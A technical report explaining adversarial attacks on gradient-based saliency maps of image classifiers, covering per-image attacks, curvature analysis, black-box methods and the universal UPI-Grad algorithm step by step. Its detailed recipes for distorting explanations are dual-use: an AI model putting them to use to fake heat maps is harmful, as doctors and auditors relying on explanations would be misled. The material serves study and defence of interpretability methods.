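# Universal attacks on gradient-based explanations of image classifiers

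## What is a gradient-based explanation, and what counts as misleading one?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "trailer truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with numerical settings, often millions of them, learned from labelled pictures. Nobody can read the reason for a particular decision off those settings, so researchers have devised methods that explain decisions after the fact. One family of these methods produces gradient-based explanations, which use derivatives of the network's output to mark the pixels that most affect the answer, usually as a heat map. People use them to check, for instance, whether a classifier has relied on the dog or on the grass behind it.

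Small changes to an image can distort such heat maps. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered images imperceptibly, without changing the label, and obtained very different explanations. They computed a separate alteration for each image. Oskouie and Farnia (2022), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Susceptible to Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, looked instead for a single small alteration that distorts explanations across a dataset when added to every image. Judging how far they succeeded requires some care because definitions vary across papers in this area.

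### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives a picture as a list $x$ of $d$ numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, $d$ is 3,072. Here, as in the formulas, each number counts as a separate pixel. The network converts $x$ into one score per category and labels the picture with the category $c$ that has the highest score. That score, $S_c(x)$, is a raw output, often called a logit, which a later step can convert into a probability.

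The conversion happens in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes them through a simple nonlinear function, very often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without such a function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to one weighted sum. The graph of the ReLU is two straight pieces that meet at a corner, with slope 0 on the left and slope 1 on the right.

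The gradient of the score is a list of $d$ slopes. Its entry for pixel $i$ is the rate at which $S_c$ rises as that pixel brightens and the others stay fixed. Finding the gradient takes little computation, because one backward pass through the network gives all the slopes.

### Two ways to score the pixels

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, is an array that gives each pixel a score for its influence on the classifier's output. The most direct one is the simple gradient, which Oskouie and Farnia write as

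$$I_{SG}(x)=\frac{\nabla_x S_c(x)}{\|\nabla_x S_c(x)\|_1}.$$

The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of all the slopes, so the absolute values in the finished map add up to 1. Ghorbani and colleagues normalise because an attacker could otherwise appear to change a map by multiplying every entry by the same number, which leaves the relative importance of the pixels unchanged.

The simple gradient describes the score only in the immediate neighbourhood of the picture. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the trouble with the function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. It climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, but it is flat beyond $x=1$. At $x=2$ the gradient is therefore zero, and the only input there is gets no credit for the rise. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a reference image $x^0$ (for object recognition they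 suggest a black one), moves in a straight line to the actual image, and accumulates the gradient on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x^0+\alpha(x-x^0)\bigr)\,d\alpha .$$

The entries add up exactly to $S_c(x)-S_c(x^0)$, a property called completeness. In practice, an average over $M$ points on the line approximates the integral, which Sundararajan and colleagues say usually takes 20 to 300 gradient calls. Oskouie and Farnia then divide the entries by the sum of their absolute values, as before. The entries then no longer add up to the change in score, but their proportions stay the same.

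A picture of two pixels is enough to work both maps out by hand. Let brightness run from 0 to 1 and let the score for "dog" be

$$S(x_1,x_2)=3-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1-2x_1)-x_2 .$$

Brightening pixel 1 raises the score until $x_1=0.5$ and has no effect after that. Brightening pixel 2 always lowers it. At the all-white picture $(1,1)$, the simple gradient is $(0,-1)$, which gives all the importance to pixel 2. For integrated gradients with a black reference, the slope for pixel 1 is 6 on the first half of the line from black to white and 0 on the second, an average of 3. The slope for pixel 2 is −1 throughout. The unnormalised map is therefore $(3,-1)$, whose sum, 2, matches $S(1,1)-S(0,0)=2-0$. Normalised, it is $(0.75,-0.25)$. Averaging over finitely many points only approximates the value of 3 for pixel 1. Five evenly spaced points give 2.4, and a hundred give 2.94.

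So two standard methods, applied to the same picture and function, give different answers about which pixel matters most, and neither is wrong. The simple gradient measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the function's output. Integrated gradients divide the difference in output between this picture and a black one among the pixels.

The choice of reference also affects the explanation. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider the function $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$. With the reference $(0,0)$, each input receives half the credit. With $(1,0)$, $x_2$ receives all of it, because only $x_2$ differs from the reference. Any comparison of maps before and after an attack must therefore keep the reference fixed, since changing it can change the map even without an attack.

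The two attack papers also treat signs differently. Ghorbani and colleagues take absolute values, so a pixel that raises the score looks the same on the map as one that lowers it by the same amount. In the example above, this turns $(0.75,-0.25)$ into $(0.75,0.25)$. Oskouie and Farnia's formulas keep the signs. Sarpong and Commey recommend that every attribution study report whether its maps are signed, absolute or normalised. This matters for attacks because a perturbation that only reverses signs completely changes a signed map but leaves an absolute one unchanged.

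### Budgets, and one perturbation for many images

A perturbation is a list $\delta$ of $d$ numbers that an attacker adds to the picture, pixel by pixel. Its size is usually measured by one of two norms. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of squares, $\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$, and the maximum norm is the largest single change, $\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$. A perturbation is norm-bounded if its norm is at most a fixed limit $\varepsilon$, written $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$.

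On an image with 3,072 entries, a Euclidean budget of 1 lets an attacker turn one entry from black to white, or shift every entry by about 0.018. A maximum-norm budget of 0.018 allows the even shift but not the change from black to white. Ghorbani and colleagues chose the maximum norm because it tightly controls changes to individual pixels. Oskouie and Farnia state their theoretical results for the Euclidean norm, so budgets from the two papers can't be compared directly without a conversion.

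A per-image attack solves a fresh problem for every picture $x_i$: find the $\delta_i$ within budget that maximises $\mathcal D\bigl(I(x_i),I(x_i+\delta_i)\bigr)$, where $I$ is the attribution map and $\mathcal D$ some measure of distance between maps. A universal perturbation is one fixed $\delta$, added unchanged to every image. Leaving aside a noise term, Oskouie and Farnia seek the one that maximises the average effect over $n$ training images:

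$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathcal D\bigl(I(x_i),\,I(x_i+\delta)\bigr).$$

They call the result a universal perturbation for interpretation, or UPI. This report uses "classification UAP" for the older universal adversarial perturbation, which is computed to change predicted labels. With equal budgets and perfect optimisation, a UPI can never beat the per-image attack on the images used to compute it, because the per-image attacker could always choose the same $\delta$. But once computed, a UPI can be applied without seeing the image in advance or running a new computation, both of which a per-image attack requires. This makes it useful when the attacker cannot see the input or the input keeps changing.

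### Label change, map change, or both

A perturbation can change the label while leaving the map much as it was, change the map but not the label, or change both. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, distinguish these outcomes in their notation. They write $f$ for the prediction and $g$ for the explanation, and an adversarial example against an explanation must satisfy both $g(f,x)\neq g(f,x')$ and $f(x)\approx f(x')$. They list the other two outcomes under backdoor attacks, in which the attacker has also tampered with the model's training. The attack is a "red herring" if the label and map both change, and a "full disguise" if the label changes but the map does not.

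An explanation is misleading in the strict sense only if the attribution map changes while the predicted label stays the same. An attribution map shows which pixels affect the score of the winning class. If a perturbation changes the label from "dog" to "cat", the new map shows which pixels affect the cat score, so one would expect it to differ from the old map. The new map may explain the wrong prediction well, in which case the failure is in the classification.

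The two-pixel classifier gives an example of the strict case. Suppose the only other category has a constant score of 1. Darkening pixel 1 from 0.51 to 0.49, with pixel 2 fixed at 1, lowers the dog score from 2 to 1.94, so the label stays the same. But the simple gradient changes from $(0,-1)$ to $(0.86,-0.14)$, which puts most of the weight on pixel 1, where there was none before. Integrated gradients barely change, from $(0.750,-0.250)$ to $(0.746,-0.254)$.

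Ghorbani and colleagues follow the strict sense by requiring their attack to keep the predicted label the same. Oskouie and Farnia constrain only the norm of $\delta$, so the label may change. A high value of their objective could therefore reflect misleading explanations, ordinary misclassification, or a mixture of the two, and distinguishing these requires a separate count of changed labels.

It matters whether the label stays the same, because small changes to an image often alter it. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel to an image and found that the network misclassified about half of the results; at 0.06 it misclassified 85%. They argue that even requiring the same label is too weak a test, because the predicted class's score can fall a long way before another class overtakes it. They therefore count two inputs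 as similar only if that score is also nearly equal. This seems reasonable if the aim is to judge the explanation method rather than the network, but most work on attacks requires only the same label.

The outcomes also differ in how they affect a human reader. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, describe a model that rightly rejects a loan application but gives a wrong explanation, so the applicant tries to fix the wrong things. If the label and map change together, a map that supports the wrong label can increase a reader's confidence in it, while one that fits neither the picture nor the label is likely to reveal the attack. However, Vadillo and colleagues compare the model's explanation with the one a person would give, not with the model's original map. The two comparisons can give different results,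 because a large change to a map that was already poor need not leave the reader any worse informed.

An explanation can mislead even when every number in it is correct. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the saliency map correctly captures the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the perturbed one. The maps differ because the network's sensitivity differs between the two images. But a doctor who looks at a heat map wants to know about the scan, and assumes the explanation holds for any scan that looks identical. The changed map is misleading in the sense that the perturbation breaks this assumption.

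### How to compare two maps

Everything so far has relied on maps being "different" without a measure of difference. Oskouie and Farnia report a dissimilarity score, the Euclidean distance between the maps divided by the size of the original:

$$\frac{\|I(x)-I(x')\|_2}{\|I(x)\|_2}.$$

A value of zero means the maps are identical. Ghorbani and colleagues use two other measures. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the pixels from most to least important; it is 1 for the same order and −1 for a complete reversal. Top-$k$ intersection counts how many of the $k$ most important pixels remain in the top $k$. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) adds the cosine of the angle between the maps and Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on whether pairs of pixels keep their order.

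These measures can contradict one another flatly. Take a four-pixel map $(0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22)$ and four possible maps after a perturbation:

| Map after perturbation | Dissimilarity score | Rank correlation | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.85, 0.08, 0.05, 0.02) | 1.31 | 1.0 | 2 of 2 |
| (0.22, 0.24, 0.26, 0.28) | 0.18 | −1.0 | 0 of 2 |
| (0.26, 0.28, 0.22, 0.24) | 0.08 | 0.6 | 2 of 2 |
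| (0.28, 0.24, 0.26, 0.22) | 0.06 | 0.8 | 1 of 2 |

Concentrating the weight on pixel 1 gives by far the largest dissimilarity score but leaves both ranking measures unchanged. Reversing the order gives the worst possible result on the ranking measures but only a modest dissimilarity score, because the entries were nearly equal to begin with. The ranking measures conflict on the bottom two rows because swapping pixels 2 and 3 changes the overall order less than swapping within each pair does, but moves a pixel out of the top two.

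Real maps have thousands of entries, many of them close in value, so the reversal case matters in practice. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise alone left less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels in common, although the maps' overall shape changed little. Kiourti and colleagues likewise warn that ranking measures may penalise changes unfairly. Of the measures Ghorbani and colleagues tried, the distance the map's centre of mass moves across the picture best matched what people perceive as a change.

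The dissimilarity score can exceed 1, as the table shows, so it is not a percentage. For a picture with 3,072 entries, a change from a perfectly even map to one concentrated on a single pixel would score about 55. If every sign in a signed map flips, the score is exactly 2, while the absolute-value version of the same map scores 0. A score of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what random noise of the same size would score on the same network.

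## How can a small change to one image alter its explanation?

Ghorbani and colleagues included random noise of the same size as a baseline when they introduced the per-image attack in 2017. Their paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2019. The networks they tested are now old, but later attacks still use their formulation. For an image $x$ with attribution map $I(x)$, they sought

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal D\bigl(I(x),I(x+\delta)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\quad \text{label}(x+\delta)=\text{label}(x).$$

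Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a real network, so the attack improves the perturbation in small steps.

### The search

Each step starts with the derivative of $\mathcal D$ with respect to every pixel, which shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel would increase the change in the map. The attack then shifts every pixel by the same amount $\alpha$ in the more damaging direction:

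$$x^{(p)}=x^{(p-1)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Bigl(\nabla \mathcal D\bigl(x,x^{(p-1)}\bigr)\Bigr).$$

Any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value is moved back to that limit. The second derivative of ReLU is zero, so Ghorbani and colleagues computed the steps on a copy of the network that used softplus, a smooth substitute, and tested the resulting images on the original network. They took 300 steps with $\alpha=0.5$. If $\varepsilon$ is 8 brightness levels out of 255, a pixel can reach its limit in 16 steps, and later steps can reverse earlier changes.

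The attack checks the label only after these steps. It keeps all 300 images and picks the one with the largest $\mathcal D$ among those that still have the original label. It therefore works only if the steps produce some strongly altered maps before the label changes.

Ghorbani and colleagues tried three choices of $\mathcal D$. The top-$k$ attack takes the set $B$ of the $k$ most important pixels in the original map and minimises their total importance, $\sum_{i\in B}I(x+\delta)_i$. Since the map always sums to 1, the importance that $B$ loses moves to other pixels, but the attack doesn't specify which ones. The mass-centre attack computes the map's centre of mass, $C(x)=\sum_i I(x)_i\,r_i$, where $r_i$ is the position of pixel $i$, and moves it as far as possible by maximising $\|C(x+\delta)-C(x)\|_2$. The targeted attack chooses a region $A$ in advance and maximises the importance inside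 it, $\sum_{i\in A}I(x+\delta)_i$.

### Effects on the maps

The main experiment used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact convolutional network, classified correctly. Ghorbani and colleagues attacked the simple gradient, integrated gradients with 100 points, and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity on an image with its activity on a reference image and passes the differences back to the pixels. The baseline attack changed every pixel by $\varepsilon$, the maximum allowed, and chose at random whether to raise or lower each one.

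Even this random baseline, at a budget of 8, produced the overlap of less than 30% in the top 1,000 pixels reported in the previous section, and it did so for all three explanation methods. A photograph of the usual size for these networks has roughly 50,000 pixels, so two unrelated maps would share about 2% of their top 1,000. The searched perturbations therefore had limited room to reduce the overlap further.

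The top-$k$ and mass-centre attacks reduced both the top-1,000 overlap and the rank correlation by similar amounts, and far more than random sign perturbations did. Ghorbani and colleagues present these results as curves against the perturbation budget and give no table of averages. Integrated gradients were the hardest to attack by both measures and by how far the centre of mass moved. The mass-centre attack produced the most visible change.

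The selection rule guarantees that the label stays the same, but Ghorbani and colleagues also found no significant change in the network's confidence, which is more informative. For targeted attacks they report only examples, because each picture needs its own target region. In one, SqueezeNet correctly recognised a trailer truck before and after the attack, but the perturbation moved the highlighted area from the truck to a cloud above it.

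### The first-order formula

For a small enough perturbation, the change in any smooth map is approximately linear:

$$I(x+\delta)-I(x)\approx J\delta .$$

The map Jacobian $J$ is a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the importance of pixel $i$ changes as pixel $j$ brightens. The unnormalised simple gradient consists of first derivatives of the class score $S$, so its Jacobian is the matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian, $H_{ij}=\partial^2S/\partial x_i\partial x_j$. If the perturbation's Euclidean length is at most $\varepsilon$, the direction that changes the map most, to first order, is the one $J$ stretches most, its leading right singular vector. The size of the change is then $\varepsilon$ times the largest singular value.

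Normalising the map changes the matrix slightly. If $s$ is the list of signs of the gradient and none of its entries is zero, then

$$J=\frac{1}{\|\nabla S\|_1}\bigl(H-I\,s^{\top}H\bigr).$$

The subtracted term removes any change that only makes the whole gradient larger or smaller.

A linear score $S=w^\top x$ has the gradient $w$ at every image, so no perturbation can change its map. Ghorbani and colleagues then consider what they call the simplest vulnerable model, $S=\varphi(w^\top x)$ with a curved function $\varphi$. The importance of pixel $i$ changes by the fraction

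$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla S)_i}=\frac{\varphi''(w^\top x)}{\varphi'(w^\top x)}\,w^\top\delta .$$

Setting $\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ makes $w^\top\delta=\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. If $w$ has Euclidean length 1 and entries of similar size, this is about $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, or $55\varepsilon$ for a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 entries and $388\varepsilon$ for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that high-dimensional inputs tend to be more fragile. They found CIFAR-10 maps harder to attack than ImageNet maps, but the two experiments also used different networks. The growth with $d$ depends on limiting $\delta$ by its maximum norm. If its Euclidean norm is at most $\varepsilon$ instead, $w^\top\delta$ cannot exceed $\varepsilon$ at any resolution.

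A more basic problem with the example is that the fraction on the right doesn't depend on $i$, so every pixel's importance changes by the same factor. As long as $\varphi'$ keeps its sign, normalisation cancels this factor and the normalised map is the same at every image. The model explains why the raw gradient can change a lot, but not why importance moves from a truck to a cloud. For that, the network needs at least two patterns that respond differently to the perturbation.

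An appendix to the same paper supplies such a case: a two-layer network $S=\sum_j v_j\,\varphi(w_j^\top x)$ whose patterns $w_j$ are at right angles to one another. The change in the gradient is

$$H\delta=\sum_j v_j\,\varphi''(w_j^\top x)\,(w_j^\top\delta)\,w_j .$$

A perturbation of a given Euclidean length changes the explanation most when it lies entirely along one pattern, the one with the largest $|v_j\varphi''(w_j^\top x)|\,\|w_j\|_2^2$. But the score rises fastest along the gradient, which is a mixture of all the patterns. If 100 patterns contribute equally to the gradient, moving along that one pattern changes the score only a tenth as fast as moving along the gradient. An attacker can therefore change the explanation a lot before the label changes.

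Ghorbani and colleagues looked for the same separation in a trained network by measuring the angle between the two directions on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and they describe the directions as orthogonal. We would expect this if the directions were unrelated, since two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are nearly always within a few degrees of perpendicular. The separation is still enough for the attack, which only requires the two directions to differ.

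The formula also suggests why integrated gradients held up better. A perturbation $\delta$ of the image moves a point a fraction $t$ of the way from the reference by only $t\delta$, and leaves the reference itself where it was. The Jacobian of the unnormalised map is accordingly

$$J_{ij}=(x_i-x_i^0)\int_0^1 t\,H_{ij}(x_t)\,dt\;+\;[i=j]\int_0^1\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}(x_t)\,dt,$$

where $x_t=x^0+t(x-x^0)$ and $[i=j]$ is 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The first term averages Hessians from the whole line and gives little weight to those near the reference. A sharp bend close to the image therefore affects only part of the integral, while the simple gradient at the image feels its full effect.

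### Curvature at constant output

An unchanged label still leaves room for the network's confidence to fall. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, tried to hold all the outputs fixed while making the map match one of their choosing. With $I^t$ for the target map and $p(x)$ for the network's outputs, they minimised

$$\|I(x+\delta)-I^t\|_2^2+\gamma\,\|p(x+\delta)-p(x)\|_2^2 ,$$

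where the number $\gamma$ sets the importance of keeping the outputs constant. They tested six explanation methods on the network VGG-16, using 100 randomly selected ImageNet images for each method. The target was the map of another random photograph, so that a picture of a dog might receive the explanation of a cat. In a demonstration, the target was an image of a sentence announcing that the explanation had been manipulated.

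The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets for all six methods. Every label stayed the same, and the median change in the list of outputs was around 0.001. This small change largely answers the objection of Kiourti and colleagues that a matching label is too weak a test of similarity. Dombrowski and colleagues obtained comparable results for the simple gradient on three other architectures. Researchers still use the attack to compare explanation methods. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) repeated it on 100 pairs of ImageNet photographs, limiting changes to 8 brightness levels per colour channel.

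Dombrowski and colleagues explain the result geometrically. All the images with the same score form a surface in the space of possible images, much as points of equal height form a contour line on a hillside. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface at every point. An attacker who keeps the score constant has to move the image along the surface. The gradient keeps its direction where the surface is flat, but a short move can change that direction a lot where the surface bends sharply.

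Two circular contours, each with a constant score, illustrate the difference. Moving 0.1 units along a circle of radius 10 turns the perpendicular direction by 0.01 radians, or about half a degree. The same move along a circle of radius 0.1 turns it by one radian, or about 57 degrees.

In many dimensions a surface can bend by different amounts in different directions, and its principal curvatures measure this bending. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for two nearby points $p$ and $q$ on the surface of a softplus network,

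$$\left\|\frac{\nabla S(p)}{\|\nabla S(p)\|_2}-\frac{\nabla S(q)}{\|\nabla S(q)\|_2}\right\|_2\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,q)\le\beta C\,d(p,q).$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value in the neighbourhood, and $d(p,q)$ is the distance between the points along the surface. The number $\beta$ sets how sharply the softplus function bends, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. On the small circle the bound is 1, close to the actual change of 0.96. The distance along a curved surface can also be much longer than the straight line between two images, so images that look alike may be far apart along the surface.

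The theorem gives an upper limit on how much the explanation can change. High curvature makes a large change possible but doesn't guarantee that a perturbation of the size allowed to the attacker can produce one. The evidence for that comes from the experiments. The limit becomes infinite as $\beta$ grows and softplus approaches ReLU, because a ReLU network's surfaces are made of flat pieces and bend only at the corners where the pieces meet.

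The two-pixel classifier from the previous section has such a corner where pixel 1 equals 0.5. The line of constant score turns by about 81 degrees there, and the gradient turns with it. Darkening pixel 1 from 0.51 to 0.49 lowered the score from 2 to 1.94. If the attacker also darkens pixel 2 from 1 to 0.94, the score returns to exactly 2, but the normalised simple gradient changes from $(0,-1)$ to $(0.86,-0.14)$.

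The first-order formula identifies promising directions, but this example also shows that it can badly underestimate how far the map will move. The second derivatives are zero on both sides of the corner, so $H\delta$ is zero, although the slope for pixel 1 jumps from 0 to 6. With ReLU replaced by softplus at $\beta=100$, the formula gives an estimate of 2.5 for the change in that slope, while the true change in the smoothed classifier is 4.6.

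The follow-up paper *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) replaced the approximation with an exact statement. For a smooth network, the change in the gradient between two images is the integral of the Hessian along any path between them. If the size of the Hessian never exceeds $H^*$, the gradient can change by at most $H^*$ times the length of the path. This version doesn't require the output to stay constant, and it extends to ReLU networks if each corner is treated as a spike in the second derivative. It also provides a basis for defences that reduce curvature.

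Dombrowski and colleagues also added random noise to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5% to 2.5% of the brightness range lowered accuracy only mildly but significantly lowered the correlation between the original and new maps. So the bending isn't confined to a few directions that only an optimiser could find. This agrees with the 2017 experiment, in which random signs also damaged the maps.

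### Newer networks and attackers with less access

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues applied a top-$k$ attack to skin photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They allowed changes of at most 2 brightness levels out of 255 and required the label to stay the same. They compared maps using structural similarity, which is based on brightness, contrast and local pattern and equals 1 for identical images. On four convolutional networks, the average similarity between the simple-gradient maps before and after the attack ranged from 0.27 to 0.45, depending on the network and dataset.

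Results varied more on four vision transformers, a newer type of network that divides a picture into patches and mixes information among them. Similarity ranged from 0.27 to 0.59 for an explanation method called LibraGrad, and from 0.53 to 1.00 for AttnLRP, which passes relevance scores backwards through the network by fixed rules. The highest scores may reflect a weak attack as much as stable explanations. For AttnLRP on one transformer and the skin photographs, similarity was 0.95 after the attack but 0.76 after ordinary JPEG compression. Compression can alter pixels by more than 2 levels, so the comparison isn't equal, but it shows that small everyday changes can change these explanations too.

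All these attacks require access to the network's internal calculations. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) attacks explanations using only the predictions and maps that a system returns. The method finds the second most likely class for a picture, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog, and takes an image that the network confidently places in that class. It then selects the entries that contribute most to the second image's map and blends them into the same positions in the first image. A number $\alpha$ sets the weight of the blend, and the method uses no iterative search.

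The tests used ImageNet with ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The measure adds up the absolute differences between two maps and divides the sum by the total absolute importance in the original. The table gives results for a blend of 6% and the top 10% of positively contributing entries. DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT maps over several reference images.

| Explanation | Network | Map change, eXIAA | Map change, Gaussian noise | Confidence change, eXIAA |
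|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | ResNet-18 | 61.3% | 52.2% | 2.5 points |
| Simple gradient | ViT-B/16 | 75.4% | 40.7% | 1.8 points |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | ResNet-18 | 52.8% | 49.9% | 2.3 points |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | ViT-B/16 | 109.3% | 56.3% | 2.4 points |

eXIAA changed the transformer's maps much more than noise did, but its advantage on ResNet-18 was small. When Pesce and colleagues blended in only the top 1% of entries, noise changed ResNet-18's DeepLIFT SHAP maps by 21.8% and the attack changed them by 17.8%. Most of the attack's effect on ResNet-18 therefore seems to come from the network's general sensitivity to disturbance.

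Even the transformer results may overstate the attack's advantage over noise. The altered images resembled the originals slightly less than the noisy ones did, so part of the advantage may come from a larger change to the picture. The measure, as defined, also doesn't normalise the maps before comparing them, so it counts a difference even when only the size of the gradient has changed. And because eXIAA inserts real features of another class, some of the change in the map may accurately reflect what the attacker added.

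Changes to individual pixels have less effect on coarser explanations. Grad-CAM, for example, produces a low-resolution heat map from a late layer of the network, and LIME usually scores whole regions of a picture. *An Evolutionary Algorithm for Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Explainable Methods* (Williams, Schrouff and Goetz, 2025) also attacks these methods, by placing semi-transparent coloured circles on the image. An evolutionary search repeatedly varies the circles and keeps the more damaging arrangements. A few numbers describe each circle, so the search adjusts far fewer values than one that changes every pixel separately. Williams and colleagues report that the attack outperformed earlier techniques on medical and natural images.

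## How is one perturbation for a whole dataset formulated and computed?

A per-image search must be repeated for every image, which takes a lot of computation when the input keeps changing and is impossible when the attacker never sees it. Oskouie and Farnia ran their per-image attacks for 150 steps, which would mean 4,500 steps a second against a camera that delivers 30 frames a second. A universal perturbation needs only one addition per frame. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) note in *Universal Adversarial Training* that an attacker may also want to disguise an object without yet knowing which object it will be.

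The attacker computes the perturbation beforehand. This requires the network and its weights, since the search differentiates through the network, and a sample of images like those it will later receive. The attacker must also know the explanation method, including the reference image if the target is integrated gradients. Correct labels aren't necessary. Oskouie and Farnia list them among the inputs to their algorithm, but no step uses them, because a map depends only on the class that the network predicts. The attacker also needs a way to add the perturbation to each picture before it reaches the classifier.

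### From changed labels to changed maps

Universal perturbations were first used to attack labels. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) found single, nearly invisible patterns that made classifiers mislabel natural images with high probability. Their algorithm goes through the images one by one. If the current $\delta$ doesn't change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would, adds it to $\delta$, and brings the total back within the budget. It stops when $\delta$ changes the labels of a chosen fraction of the images. Shafahi and colleagues point out that this is slow, because it solves a separate problem for each image, and that it may never converge.

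They replaced the target fraction with an average:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\bigl(y_i,\,f(x_i+\delta)\bigr).$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label of image $x_i$, $f$ is the network, and $\ell$ is the training loss, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. On ImageNet, this approach found perturbations 13 times faster than the older algorithm, and these perturbations cut the accuracy of several networks to below 20%.

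Oskouie and Farnia keep this structure but replace the loss with the distance between two attribution maps:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb E_{Z}\bigl[\mathcal D_i(\delta+Z)\bigr],\qquad\text{where}\quad \mathcal D_i(v)=\mathcal D\bigl(I(x_i),I(x_i+v)\bigr).$$

$Z$ is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every entry, and $\mathbb E_Z$ is the average over $Z$. Oskouie and Farnia choose $\sigma$ much smaller than $\varepsilon$, and they include the noise because the gradient would otherwise be zero at $\delta=0$. For $\mathcal D$ they use the squared Euclidean distance, $\|I(x_i)-I(x_i+\delta+Z)\|_2^2$.

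The usual classification loss has no upper limit, so one badly misclassified image could in principle dominate the average. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap the loss of each image at a fixed value. An attack on explanation maps does not need this cap, because the squared distance between two normalised maps cannot exceed 4. The absolute values in each map add up to 1, so its Euclidean length is at most 1 and two maps are at most 2 apart.

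Some images still count for much more than others in the objective. Suppose one map spreads its importance evenly over 100 pixels and another over 1,000, and a perturbation moves all the importance in each map to as many new pixels as it originally covered. The squared distances between the original and perturbed maps are 0.02 and 0.002, so the image with the more concentrated map contributes ten times as much to the objective. The dissimilarity score, which divides the distance by the size of the original map, is 1.41 for both. Oskouie and Farnia optimise the squared distance but report the dissimilarity score, and the perturbation that maximises the first need not maximise the second.

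An average also does not show how many images are affected, since the same value can come from a moderate change to every map or a large change to half of them. The original algorithm for labels instead aimed to change the predictions for a given fraction of the images. Averaging is still the usual choice for classification UAPs, according to *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025). That paper also describes a harder variant, which first moves each training image a short distance to the point where its loss is lowest and then looks for a $\delta$ that raises the loss there. An attacker could similarly train on nearby versions of each image whose maps are hardest to change.

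### UPI-Grad, line by line

UPI-Grad is the method that Oskouie and Farnia use to maximise their objective directly. It works through the training images in minibatches, which are small groups of images:

1. Set $\delta$ to a random draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Take the next minibatch $B$ and draw new noise $z$ of the same kind.
3. Compute the average gradient over the minibatch, $g=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\nabla_\delta\,\|I(x)-I(x+z+\delta)\|_2^2$.
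4. Take a step in that direction: $\delta\leftarrow\delta+\alpha g$.
5. If $\delta$ is now longer than the budget allows, shrink it: $\delta\leftarrow\delta/\max\{1,\|\delta\|/\varepsilon\}$.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every minibatch, go through the whole dataset a set number of times, and return $\delta$.

All the images in a minibatch share one draw of noise, which gives a crude estimate of the average over $Z$. Each step uses a new draw, so the errors tend to cancel over many steps.

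Step 3 takes most of the computation. By the chain rule, each image contributes

$$2\,J(x+z+\delta)^{\top}\bigl(I(x+z+\delta)-I(x)\bigr),$$

where $J$ is the map Jacobian. The bracket is the change in the map so far, and $J^\top$ converts it into the pixel changes that would enlarge it fastest. An image whose map has already moved a long way therefore tends to pull harder on $\delta$ than one whose map has barely moved. For the simple gradient, the attacker needs a smooth substitute for ReLU here too, as in the per-image attack. For integrated gradients, the computer must differentiate through the gradients at all $M$ points on the line, which makes each step roughly $M$ times as expensive.

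In step 5, UPI-Grad shrinks all entries of the perturbation by the same factor, which reduces its strength but keeps its direction. Ghorbani and colleagues instead clip each pixel separately, which can change the direction.

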